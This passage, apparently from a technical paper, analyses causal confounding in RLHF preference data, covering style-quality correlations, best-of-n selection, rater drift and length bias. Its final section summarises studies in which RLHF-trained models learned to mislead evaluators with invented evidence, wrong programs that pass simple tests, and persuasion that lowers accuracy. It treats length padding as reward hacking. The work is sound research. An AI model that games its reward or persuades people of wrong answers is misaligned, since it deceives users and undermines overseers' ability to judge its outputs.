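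Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove a similar result for predictions that affect outcomes. If a lender uses a fixed formula to calculate interest rates from applicants' features, its data cannot in general separate the effect of the rate from the effect of the features. One of their remedies is random variation in the predictions. Sampling also makes a language model's responses vary somewhat randomly, but this helps only for features that the policy still varies independently of quality.

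### Stating which mechanisms two rounds share

*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) develops a notation for carrying causal findings from one population to another. A selection diagram is a causal graph with an added square for each mechanism that might differ between the two populations, and an arrow from that square to the variable the mechanism determines. A variable without a square has the same mechanism in both populations.

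For two rounds of RLHF in which only the policy changed, squares point to style and quality but not to the label. Leaving out a square for the label means assuming that raters, guidelines and questions were effectively the same in both rounds. That assumption has to come from knowledge of how the developer collected the data. Pearl and Bareinboim show that two selection diagrams can fit the same observed data yet require different formulas for transferring a result. If every variable has a square, nothing transfers. They also exclude differences caused by how researchers select their samples, which would include deleting comparisons because of their labels.

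One of their examples closely resembles the problem with style. Researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to apply the results to New York, where the population is older. If they know the effect for each age group, they can average these effects, weighting each by that group's share of New York's population. If they recorded only language skill, which is correlated with age but has no effect of its own, the effect at each skill level may not carry over, since people with the same skill may differ in age between the cities. Length can stand in for correctness as language skill stands in for age here.

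When quality is measured, the corresponding formula for a given prompt is

P₂(l | do(s)) = Σ_q P₁(l | s, q) · P₂(q).

The formula combines the first round's label mechanism with the second round's distribution of quality. For developer A's new policy, exactly one response is correct in half of the pairs. If a randomly chosen response in each pair were lengthened without changing its correctness, it would be the only correct response in 25% of pairs and the only wrong one in another 25%. The longer response would win 0.25 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% + 0.25 × 20% = 50% of the time, so length has no effect. The formula assumes that changing style does not affect quality. If padding a response introduces errors, P₂(q) must be replaced by P₂(q | do(s)), the distribution of quality after the padding.

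Pearl and Bareinboim also describe how using a finding can change the mechanism behind it. Once a trial shows that a marker such as cholesterol predicts heart disease, manufacturers rush to sell products that lower it, which changes the relation between treatment and marker. Similarly, in RLHF, when a reward model learns that responses with headings tend to win, training makes the policy write more headings.

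### Using rounds to find stable relations

A selection diagram starts from assumptions about which mechanisms are stable. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) introduced invariant causal prediction, a method that instead looks for stable relations in data from several environments. It relies on the fact that the distribution of an outcome, given all its direct causes, stays the same when anything other than the outcome's own mechanism changes. The method tests every set of candidate causes, rejects any set whose relation to the outcome differs between environments, and keeps only the variables that appear in all the remaining sets.

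Developer A's two rounds can serve as environments, with "the longer response won" as the outcome. The empty set of predictors fails the method's test for a stable relation, because the longer response's share of wins differs between the rounds. Correctness passes, because the longer response wins 80%, 50% or 20% of the time in both rounds, depending on which response is correct. It is the only variable the method returns. If the outcome were instead "the first response won", with the order random, the share would be 50% in both rounds, so the empty set would pass and the method would return no causes.

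If its assumptions hold, the method has at most a chosen probability, such as 5%, of identifying a false cause. It may miss real causes, and with a single environment it finds none. Having several rounds therefore helps, as long as the label mechanism stays fixed. A developer with only one round can split the data from it into environments using any variable that the labels do not influence, such as the topic of the prompt or the snapshot that wrote the responses.

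The main obstacle is again the missing measure of quality. Without the correctness column, no set of predictors passes in developer A's data. The same result would appear if correctness were available but the raters had changed their rule. Peters and colleagues mainly consider cases without hidden common causes, but a policy that shapes both style and unmeasured quality is a hidden common cause.

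### When a one-round fit carries over

A model of the labels from one round remains valid in the next if four conditions hold together.

The label mechanism must be the same. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, rely on this when they reweight old comparisons to resemble those of a new policy. The weight of a comparison is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The label's probability appears in both and cancels, leaving

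w = [π_new(y | x) · π_new(y′ | x)] / [π_old(y | x) · π_old(y′ | x)].

If raters' standards have changed, the terms do not cancel, and these weights are wrong.

The model must also include every feature that influences the label and whose relation to the other features may change between rounds. A reward model that takes the whole text as input comes closer to meeting this requirement than a regression on length and formatting.

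The third condition is overlap, which means that the old data must cover the combinations of features that the new policy produces. Ackermann and colleagues note that a language model meets this requirement formally, because it gives every possible response some probability. *Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) distinguishes deterministic positivity, roughly whether a combination can occur at all, from stochastic positivity, roughly whether it turns up in the sample. RLHF data mostly fall short on stochastic positivity. If the new policy is ten times as likely as the old one to write each response in a pair, that pair has a weight of 100. Ackermann and colleagues' error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight. Its sampling-error term shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons, so offsetting a maximum weight of 100 in that term takes 10,000 times as many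 comparisons.

Finally, the model must be flexible enough to fit the label mechanism. Suppose raters care only about length and prefer a 300-word response to a 100-word or 500-word one by 1 in log-odds. In the first round, 90% of pairs compare 100 with 300 words and 10% compare 300 with 500. A model that allows only a constant effect per extra 200 words estimates that effect at +0.78. In the second round the proportions are reversed, and the estimate is −0.78. The estimate changes sign even though the raters have not changed, length is measured, and both kinds of pair occur in both rounds. A model with a separate score for each length would estimate the same preferences each time.

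Ackermann and colleagues argue that reward models generally cannot represent human preferences exactly, so even unlimited data from the first policy would give the wrong model for later ones. The problem is probably worse for a regression on a few style features than for a large reward model. But a more flexible model depends more on overlap. A straight line fitted to responses of 100 to 300 words can predict a score for 500 words, though the prediction may be wrong. A model with a separate score for each length can't make that prediction until raters have judged responses that long.

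## How training on a reward changes the correlation between style and quality

How a new policy combines style and quality depends on what the reward model rewards and how the developer trains the policy with it. We can calculate both effects exactly in a simple model with two features.

### Two features and a linear reward

Suppose each response to a given prompt has a quality q and a style s, and that both are numbers with a joint normal distribution. Their covariance, Cov(q, s), is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. The reward model scores a response as

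r = w_q · q + w_s · s.

The weights w_q and w_s belong to the reward model and may differ from the weights that raters give to quality and style.

As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy under the KL penalty is proportional to π_ref · e^(r/β). Statisticians call this reweighting exponential tilting. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that no other policy does as well. In the notation used here, the proof shows that every policy π satisfies

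average reward − β · KL(π, π_ref) = β · log Z − β · KL(π, π*),

where π* is the tilted policy and Z is the average of e^(r/β) over the reference policy's responses. The first term on the right is the same for every π. The second is zero if π equals π* and negative otherwise.

### Ideal KL-penalised training moves only the averages

The effect of tilting is easiest to see with one feature z that has mean 0 and variance 1. Its density is proportional to e^(−z²/2). Multiplying by e^(az) gives the exponent −z²/2 + az, which equals −(z − a)²/2 plus a constant. This is a normal distribution with mean a and the same variance. With two features, the same algebra leaves both variances and the covariance unchanged, and moves the means by

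change in mean quality = [w_q · Var(q) + w_s · Cov(q, s)] / β,

change in mean style = [w_s · Var(s) + w_q · Cov(q, s)] / β.

Style can therefore change even if the reward doesn't depend on it, so longer responses after training don't prove that the reward model rewards length. With variances of 1, a correlation of 0.3, w_q = 1, w_s = 0 and β = 1, mean quality rises by 1 and mean style by 0.3, because better responses already tended to have more of that style. Keeping mean style constant would require w_s = −0.3.

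One set of experiments supports treating rewards as normally distributed, but it doesn't test whether style and quality are jointly normal. In the model, the average reward rises by Var(r)/β and the KL divergence K is Var(r)/(2β²), so the gain is √(2K) times the standard deviation of the reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives the same square-root growth as an upper limit when true rewards are independent normal variables, with a ceiling that depends on the number of comparisons. In the paper's experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human raters, and smaller reward models learned from its labels. The predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

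For the covariance to stay constant, the reward must also be linear. *How to Guide Your Flow* (2026) considers a reward that peaks at a target value a, r = −(x − a)². If the original variance is 1, multiplying probabilities by e^(r/β) with β = 2 reduces it to one half. A reward model that prefers medium-length answers would therefore make lengths more uniform. An interaction between the features changes their correlation. If the reward includes a term h · q · s, for instance because headings are rewarded more on correct responses, two initially independent features with variance 1 end up with a correlation of h/β.

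Many real features are not normally distributed either. Correctness and the presence of headings, for example, are yes-or-no properties. Suppose 40% of responses have both, 40% have neither, and 10% have each one alone, so the correlation is 0.60. If tilting triples a response's weight for being correct and triples it again for having headings, the correlation falls to 0.49, because most responses now have both. However, if two features are independent and the reward adds their contributions, tilting leaves them independent whatever their distributions.

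### Best-of-n selection also lowers the correlation

Best-of-n selection, the core of Meta's rejection sampling, keeps the highest-scoring of n responses to a prompt. We assume the next policy learns to imitate the selected responses perfectly.

Under a joint normal distribution, each feature splits into a part that is proportional to the reward and a remainder that is independent of it. Selection changes only the distribution of the reward. Its mean rises by m standard deviations and its variance is multiplied by v, where m and v are the mean and variance of the largest of n standard normal draws. For n = 4, m is 1.029 and v is 0.492. Adding the unchanged remainders back gives

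new Cov(q, s) = old Cov(q, s) − (1 − v) · Cov(q, r) · Cov(s, r) / Var(r).

If the reward correlates positively with both features, the covariance falls. The correlation falls too whenever both weights are positive and the original correlation was zero or higher.

This happens because a response can be selected for its quality, its style or a moderate amount of both. If a selected response has a plain style, it was probably chosen for its quality, and if it is poor, it was probably chosen for its style. This is Berkson's paradox, in which two independent causes become correlated among cases selected on their common effect, here the reward.

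### A worked example with the best of four

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. In the old policy, q and s are independent with variance 1, and the reward is r = q + s, so Var(r) = 2. The new policy's responses are like the highest-reward response out of four sampled from the old policy.

Each mean rises by 1.029/√2 = 0.728. Each variance falls to 1 − 0.508/2 = 0.746, and the covariance falls from 0 to −0.254. The correlation in the new policy is therefore −0.254/0.746 = −0.34.

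Raters see pairs, so the relevant quantities are the differences Δq and Δs. In within-version pairs, these have the same correlation as the features: 0 for the old policy and −0.34 for the new one. In cross-version pairs, the new response is on average better and has more of the style. With the two responses in random order, the covariance of the differences is

0 − 0.254 + 0.728² = 0.276,

and the variance of each is 1 + 0.746 + 0.530 = 2.276. The correlation is +0.12, although it is not positive within either version.

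Now let a rater report a strength of preference equal to Δq + 0.2 · Δs plus random noise. The rule is the same for every pair, and the true effect of style is 0.2. If quality is missing from the regression, the coefficient on style becomes

apparent style effect = 0.2 + Cov(Δq, Δs) / Var(Δs).

This is the omitted-variable formula. The second term is the regression's prediction of quality from style, multiplied by the rater's weight of 1 on quality. The table also shows ideal KL-penalised training with β = 1.37, which moves both means by the same 0.728.

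| Comparisons used | Best of four: correlation of Δq and Δs | Best of four: apparent style effect | KL-penalised: correlation of Δq and Δs | KL-penalised: apparent style effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both responses from the old policy | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Both from the new policy | −0.34 | −0.14 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Equal mixture of the two kinds above | −0.15 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.20 |
| One old, one new | +0.12 | 0.32 | +0.21 | 0.41 |

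With best-of-four selection, a developer who analysed only the new policy's pairs would conclude that raters dislike the style. A developer who used cross-version pairs would overestimate its appeal by more than half. With ideal KL-penalised training, within-version pairs give the correct estimate in both rounds, but only because style and quality were independent at the start. If their initial correlation were 0.3, within-version pairs would give the same incorrect estimate, 0.50, in both rounds.

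Real labels record only which response won. With Bradley–Terry labels, leaving out quality also shrinks the coefficient towards zero, because the missing variation acts like extra noise. By a standard approximation, the best-of-four values for old, new and cross-version pairs become roughly 0.15, −0.12 and 0.24, with their signs unchanged.

Repeating the step with the same reward model strengthens the pattern. The developer picks the best of four responses that are each already like the best of four, which is equivalent to picking the best of sixteen from the original policy. The correlation within the resulting version is −0.54, and the apparent style effect is −0.34. In practice, the developer would usually train a new reward model first, which changes the weights.

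### Pooling versions can reverse a correlation

The cross-version result arises because the policy version affects both style and quality, which creates a backdoor path between them. The style of a response is evidence of which version wrote it, and therefore of its quality.

The same thing happens when a developer pools responses from several rounds. Suppose each of two versions wrote 100 responses:

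| Version | Short responses | Of these, correct | Long responses | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 48 (60%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Second | 20 | 18 (90%) | 80 | 64 (80%) |
| Both | 100 | 66 (66%) | 100 | 74 (74%) |

Within each version, long responses are correct ten percentage points less often than short ones. In the pooled data, they are correct eight points more often, because most long responses come from the better version. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

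The reversal also appears in the labels. Suppose that developer A's original raters, who ignore length, judge these responses. If the responses' errors are independent, a long response beats a short one 47% of the time when both come from the same version, and 52% of the time when both come from the pooled data. Analysing each version separately would remove the reversal, but the correlation within each version would still make these raters appear to dislike length.

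Pooling within-version pairs from several rounds is less harmful, since each pair still compares two responses from one policy. The pooled coefficient is an average of the coefficients from each round, with more weight on rounds in which style varies more. In the worked example it was 0.05, which is neither the true effect nor the apparent effect in either round.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found Simpson's paradox in data pooled over prompts and training checkpoints. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a language model to check each response against a list of criteria. In the pooled data, responses that met more criteria seemed to contain about as many false claims as other responses, or fewer. Prompt difficulty was the common cause, since responses to hard prompts met fewer criteria and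 contained more errors. After the researchers subtracted each prompt's average, the correlation between criteria met and false claims was positive, at 0.18.

Their correction removes differences between prompts but deliberately keeps differences between checkpoints. It shows that criteria met and false claims tend to rise together during training, but not whether responses from the same checkpoint that meet more criteria also contain more false claims. Testing this would require several responses per prompt from the same checkpoint.

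### How much of the reward gain comes from length

Outside such models, researchers have measured changes in average style much more often than changes in its correlation with quality. Singhal and colleagues examined how much of a policy's reward gain during PPO comes from longer responses. They grouped responses from before and after training by length, in 20-token intervals, and calculated how much the reward rose within each group. Dividing this by the total rise gives the share of the gain that length does not explain.

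Under the normal model, this share should be 1 − c², where c is the reward's correlation with length. This is because tilting raises the average reward in proportion to its variance, and at a fixed length the reward keeps a fraction 1 − c² of its variance. The table compares this prediction with the measurements.

| Preference data and source of labels | Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | Correlation of reward and length | Predicted share not due to length | Measured share |
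|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT questions, human raters | 100 → 230 | 0.72 | 48% | 2% |
| Stack Exchange questions, user votes | 203 → 257 | 0.55 | 70% | 53% |
| RLCD conversations, automatic labels | 59 → 94 | 0.67 | 55% | 27% |

In all three cases, training relied more on length than ideal KL-penalised training would. The comparison is rough, because the correlations describe responses to the same prompt, while the length groups mix responses to different prompts. For WebGPT and Stack Exchange, the lengths before and after training hardly overlap, so the within-group estimates rest on few responses. Tripling the weight of the KL penalty left more overlap, but the measured shares were still below the predictions, at 15%, 57% and 19%.

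A likely reason is that real training does not reach the ideal policy and makes the easiest changes first. Adding a paragraph is easier than getting a fact right. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the same explanation for the spread of bold type and lists. If so, how much style shifts relative to quality depends on how easily the policy can change each one, as well as on the reward weights.

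Singhal and colleagues also trained policies on a reward that measured only how close a response came to a target length. Language models acting as raters preferred the resulting responses to the original model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. On the other two datasets, the length-only reward did slightly better than the learned one. Even if the simulated raters like length, that can't fully explain these results, because picking the longest of eight responses from the original model gave longer WebGPT answers than the length-only policy did, and these won only 48% of the time. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty kept the policy from adding repetitive text and so pushed it towards more descriptive answers. The results match the formula for mean quality, which predicts that rewarding style alone (w_q = 0) also raises quality when the covariance is positive.

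### Style over several iterations

Repeated training can make these changes much larger. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, ran three iterations of DPO on a 7-billion-parameter chat model. The first iteration used existing responses from a public dataset. In the other two, both responses in each pair came from the latest checkpoint. A fixed reward model labelled these pairs, so changes in human raters cannot explain the results.

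By the third iteration, the policy's average response was almost three times as long as GPT-4's. Its raw win rate against GPT-4 was 57.6%, but only 45.5% after a statistical correction for length. The researchers then repeated the second and third iterations with a length penalty. Responses stayed close to GPT-4's in length, and the corrected win rate rose to 50.5%, so much of the extra length was unnecessary for the improvement. In the normal model, the penalty made the style weight negative enough to offset the other rewarded features' effect on length.

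Length can also differ sharply between winners and losers within a single round. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) let a DPO-trained model label its own responses, using the reward implied by its probabilities. For each prompt, they sampled several responses and paired the highest-reward response with the lowest. In the first round, the winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers. They then subtracted 0.023 from the reward per character, a value chosen to bring the average gap close to zero. With this penalty, the winners were on average 21 characters shorter than the losers.

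In the normal model, this gap depends on how strongly the reward correlates with length and on how much lengths vary. Pairing the best response with the worst also widens it. The gap does not directly measure whether long responses are better. If they are, forcing the gap to zero removes some of the quality signal along with the bias.

Human-labelled data show a smaller gap in length. In about 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, Zhang and colleagues found that winning answers averaged 192 words and losing answers 160. The answers came from more than 70 models, so, as with cross-version pairs, some of the gap may arise because better models also wrote longer answers.

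The experiments by Zhang and colleagues also test whether style can spread without a direct reward. They deleted every comparison that contained bold type or lists, then trained a reward model on the rest. In pairs that differed only by a list, the model preferred the version with the list 51% of the time, which is close to indifference. Yet a policy trained with DPO on its labels used more lists than before. One explanation is that lists tended to appear with something else the reward model favored. That might include bold type, since the model still preferred bold text 57.5% of the time.

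Another experiment used a reward model deliberately trained to favour bold type and lists. Training a policy with it on 60,000 prompts at once increased the policy's use of both. Splitting the prompts into three successive iterations, with new responses each time, increased it more. The first iteration alone, with 20,000 prompts, had about as much effect as the single large run.

### Recent measurements

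Training on a reward does not inevitably make responses longer. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods, all starting from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The researchers ran one method for three iterations with each of two reward models of the same size, trained on the same preference data. Responses were 65% longer with the model that represents a preference along several dimensions than with the one that gives each response a single Bradley–Terry score. The researchers' own method, which uses the multidimensional model but rescales each dimension separately, produced shorter responses than either of those runs. The starting distribution was the same in every case, so the differences came from the reward and how each method used it.

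Responses have also grown longer in training where language models check them against written criteria. This procedure resembles RLHF but does not use human comparisons. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), average answers to legal and financial questions grew from about 1,900 and 2,400 tokens to about 4,900. These runs had no effective KL penalty, and the paper notes that its data do not show whether the added length was useful elaboration or padding.

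During a medical training run by Mahmoud and colleagues, responses grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Three language models rated the first and last versions on seven-point scales, without seeing the training criteria. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02. Cross-version pairs from this run would therefore make length look worse than it is, the opposite of the worked example. This can happen in the normal model if the reward depends mostly on style and style correlates negatively with quality. For example, with a correlation of −0.5, w_q = 0.2, w_s = 1 and β = 1, mean style rises by 0.9 and mean quality falls by 0.3. The direction of confounding by version thus depends on whether training improved the quality that raters care about.

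All these studies measure averages. *R²PO* (2026) is a rare paper that directly measures how length relates to correctness before and after training, using 100 school mathematics problems. Before training, wrong answers averaged 281 tokens and correct ones 212. After 100 steps of GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, wrong answers averaged 295 tokens and correct ones still averaged 212. The gap widened from 70 to 83 tokens, so length had become a somewhat stronger sign of error. But a change of 14 tokens on 100 problems could easily be chance. Answers to harder problems also tend to be longer and more often wrong, so the gap partly reflects the choice of problems.

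## How the labels change as responses improve

In the Llama 2 data, the share of near-ties (pairs rated "negligibly better" or "unsure") rose sharply over the batches, while the share rated "significantly better" fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to the improving policy, since it is hard to choose between two good responses. If they are right, only the response distribution changed, but if annotators instead became stricter or more tired, then how they label a given pair changed.

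### Near-ties give style more weight

On held-out comparisons, Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with the annotators on 80.7% of "significantly better" pairs, 67.5% of "better" pairs, 60.9% of "slightly better" pairs and 54.7% of near-ties. Annotators also agree less with one another when the two responses are similar. Average accuracy therefore drops as near-ties become more common, even if neither the raters nor the reward model change. For example, if the shares of the four ratings moved from 30%, 30%, 25% and 15% to 10%, 25%, 35% and 30%, average accuracy at Meta's rates would fall from 68% to 63%.

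Style also counts for more in close pairs. Suppose the log-odds that the first response wins are

Δq + 0.2 · Δs,

where the differences in quality and style are independent and normally distributed, and Δs has variance 1. Style then contributes 0.04 to the variance of the log-odds, and quality contributes Var(Δq). The raters' weights are the same in every row of this table:

| Variance of Δq | Style's share of the explained variance | Pairs in which style outweighs quality | Apparent style effect |
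|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1% | 3% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 4% | 6% | 0.17 |
| 0.25 | 14% | 12% | 0.19 |

The last column gives the approximate coefficient from a Bradley–Terry model fitted on style alone. Leaving out quality shrinks the coefficient below its true value of 0.2, but the shrinkage is smaller when the quality differences are small. A developer could easily mistake the increase from 0.13 to 0.19 for a growing preference for the style.

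Chance mostly decides near-ties. The Bradley–Terry model implies noise with a variance of about 3.3 in every comparison, so quality and style together account for 55% of the total variance in the first row but 8% in the last.

Meta gave clear preferences more influence in training by subtracting a margin m from the score difference:

loss = −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser) − m).

In one version, the margin m was 3 for "significantly better" pairs and 0 for near-ties. When the two scores are equal, the gradient on each score is 0.95 for a "significantly better" pair and 0.5 for a near-tie. Accuracy on "significantly better" pairs was 80.7%, compared with 79.1% without a margin, and accuracy on near-ties stayed about the same.

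*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) partly tested whether people judge responses of similar quality by the same rule they use when the difference is larger. It estimated how features of a response were related to people's choices in the first turn of a conversation, then applied those weights to later turns, where both responses came from the same model and were probably closer in quality. The weights correctly predicted 54.8% of 17,908 choices. Longer responses were still more likely to be chosen, which is consistent with people's preferences staying the same while the labels became noisier.

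The weight of 0.2 is only an assumption, and length may matter much more. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the better of two outputs was nearly always the longer one. When the researchers generated new outputs with the lengths reversed, the share of judgements favouring the better output fell from 74.4% to 42.8% for pairs of excellent and intermediate outputs. If the reversal only changed the sign of length's effect, length contributed about 16 percentage points and quality about 9. However, fitting an excellent answer into fewer words probably removes some of its content, and the study can't separate the effect of that loss from the effect of length.

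### Preferences for a medium length

A fixed taste for medium lengths can also seem to change, as in the earlier example of raters who preferred 300 words to 100 or 500. A smooth version of that curve shows how the slope depends on the policy's average length. Suppose a response of L tokens loses (L − 300)²/40,000 in log-odds, so that raters like 300 tokens best. They then choose a 300-token response over an equally good one of 200 or 400 tokens 56% of the time. For two equally good responses of lengths L and L′, the log-odds that the first wins are

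(L − L′) · (600 − L − L′) / 40,000.

Longer responses tend to win when the two lengths average less than 300 tokens, and shorter ones when they average more. If a policy's responses average 200 tokens, a regression on length gives a slope of about +0.5 per 100 tokens. If the next policy's responses average 400 tokens, the slope is about −0.5. With an average of 300, length seems not to matter. The slopes differ only because the distribution of lengths has changed. Adding the difference in squared lengths, L² − L′², as a second predictor would recover the same curve in each round if lengths vary enough within the round.

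Votes on Compar:IA, a French government website where users compare two anonymous models, show a flattening of this kind. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 of them. Each standard deviation of extra length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers but only 6.3% higher odds among longer ones. More list items went with 13.8% higher odds in pairs of low-ranked models but 5.4% lower odds in pairs of high-ranked ones. These are associations, so the direction for lists may have reversed because lists relate differently to quality in stronger models' answers.

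Reward models trained on human comparisons show a similar curve. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's score from length alone. The predicted score rose steeply with length for short responses, levelled off for longer ones, and in some cases fell slightly for very long ones. Quality could vary with length here too, so the curve does not isolate the raters' taste for length.

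### Stricter verdicts on unchanged models

Detecting a real change in judgement requires keeping the responses the same, or at least the models that write them. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes, all comparing models whose versions stayed fixed between May 2023 and August 2024. Voters did not know which models they were judging and could choose either answer, a tie or "both are bad".

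For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The same voter judging the same pair also became harsher, by 2.30 points a month, so a changing pool of voters does not explain the rise. People who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Controlling for the language, subject and difficulty of prompts barely reduced the trend. However, the vote log identifies voters only by network address. It also contains no text, so the prompts may have changed in ways that these controls miss.

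Judgments about which answer was better were much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner had no trend, while "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. Chen and colleagues describe a voter who rejects both answers if neither reaches a threshold, and otherwise picks the better one. Raising the threshold produces more rejections but does not change which answer is better. In the Bradley–Terry model the threshold cancels out, like a constant added to both scores. Asking only which response is better therefore largely protects a developer from this kind of drift, but asking whether a response is acceptable does not.

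Voters could have shifted weight between style and quality without changing the ranking, because the study defines the stronger model by its votes, which reflect both. Voters may also have begun reading more closely and noticing more errors, which would strengthen the effect of quality on the label. The data can't distinguish closer reading from a higher threshold.

The share of ties on fixed pairs did not change, which favours Touvron and colleagues' explanation of the near-ties in the Llama 2 data. The comparison is imperfect because Meta's annotators had no "both are bad" option. If they also became harsher, they may have marked some pairs "unsure" when they thought both responses were bad.

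### New guidelines, new annotators and fatigue

Developers can change the label mechanism on purpose by revising the guidelines, as Nie and colleagues did after a surge in emoji. Telling annotators to ignore formatting weakens the arrow from formatting to the label but rarely removes it. Guidelines can also change what annotators mean by quality. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, note that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. A guideline that specifies one of these meanings changes which responses annotators choose, even if their own values stay the same.

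Replacing annotators changes the average effect of a response's features on the labels, even if no annotator's preferences change. Suppose that when two responses are equally good, one annotator in five chooses the one with headings 75% of the time and the others are indifferent. The response with headings then wins 55% of such pairs. If recruitment raises the share of annotators who favor headings to one half, it wins 62.5%. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed annotators with highly inconsistent answers from a dataset of harm ratings, the majority verdict reversed for 18.6% of prompts.

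Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that people often construct a preference on the spot when a question is ambiguous or involves values, while clear differences in quality probably produce stable preferences. If raters rely on length only when they can't tell which response is better, the weight they give it depends on the quality gap. Raters may follow the same rule in every round, but a model with a single coefficient for length would give a higher estimate as responses become closer in quality.

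An individual annotator's accuracy can also change during a single session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined people sorting small photographs into ten categories. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points for 18 annotators between the first and second halves of their session. Such a decline is easy to detect when every image has a correct label, but preference comparisons have none, so it may be hard to distinguish a tired rater from one with unusual preferences.

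*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* formalises this by letting the reward depend on the rater's state z, such as rested or tired. The labels then reflect an average over states:

P(y preferred to y′) = Σ_z P(z) · σ(r(x, y | z) − r(x, y′ | z)).

Suppose rested raters choose the correct response 85% of the time and tired ones 65%. If a quarter of the labels come from tired raters, raters choose the correct response 80% of the time overall, and if three quarters do, the rate falls to 70%. In a causal graph that includes the rater's state, this is a change only in the distribution of states, but in a graph that omits it, the change appears as a weaker effect of quality on the label. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove the effect. The paper proposes ways to test for such shifts but does not measure one.

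Raters may also grow tired of a style, although the evidence is indirect. In the Compar:IA votes, responses with one standard deviation more bold type had 30.1% higher odds of winning after a single question, but only 7.4% higher odds in longer conversations. Users may have become less impressed by bold type as they read more of it, but they also chose whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways. In the Chatbot Arena data, seeing a stronger model in one comparison did not make a voter harsher in the next, so if reading good responses raises people's standards, it probably does so gradually.

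### Responses that persuade raters

A policy might also learn to write wrong answers that raters accept. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two 7-billion-parameter models. One answered multiple-choice questions about long stories and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. The researchers trained the first model with two reward models, one built for this task and one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. The programming reward required only that a program pass two simple tests, because human evaluators relied on a few simple tests of their own.

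The researchers then showed people responses from before and after training, without saying which were which. For the reading questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the story. For the programs, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run the code. Participants earned more for correct judgements. They approved responses from after training 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the share of correct responses barely increased.

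| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong responses they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the evaluators wrote. On the reading task, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Less effort does not explain the evaluators' errors, because they used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model.

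Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute what caused these results. They found that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models did not see the stories at all. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

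They also ran the new setup with the original restrictions on the stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the original result also depended on other details of the setup. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain on the other two setups. Wen and colleagues told them that the reward models' limited information was intentional, because real evaluators lack time to check long texts. The human results remain good evidence that people accept more wrong answers from a policy whose reward couldn't take correctness into account, but weak evidence that RLHF usually has this effect when raters and reward models can check the answers.

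Two other experiments confirm that language models can mislead people, but one rewarded persuasion directly and the other instructed the model to persuade, so neither shows how often ordinary preference training produces misleading answers. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that when training for persuasion made models more persuasive, it also tended to make their statements less accurate. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes this training as sampling several responses and letting a trained judge model choose among them, which resembles Meta's rejection sampling. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human persuaders argued for right or wrong answers to quiz questions. When arguing for wrong ones, the humans lowered people's accuracy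 by 7.8 percentage points, and Claude lowered it by more.

A more persuasive policy changes which texts a rater sees, but not the label the rater would give to a particular pair. In a causal graph that includes persuasiveness, only the response distribution changes. A graph with only length and correctness would show a weaker effect of correctness on the label, because wrong answers now come with better arguments.

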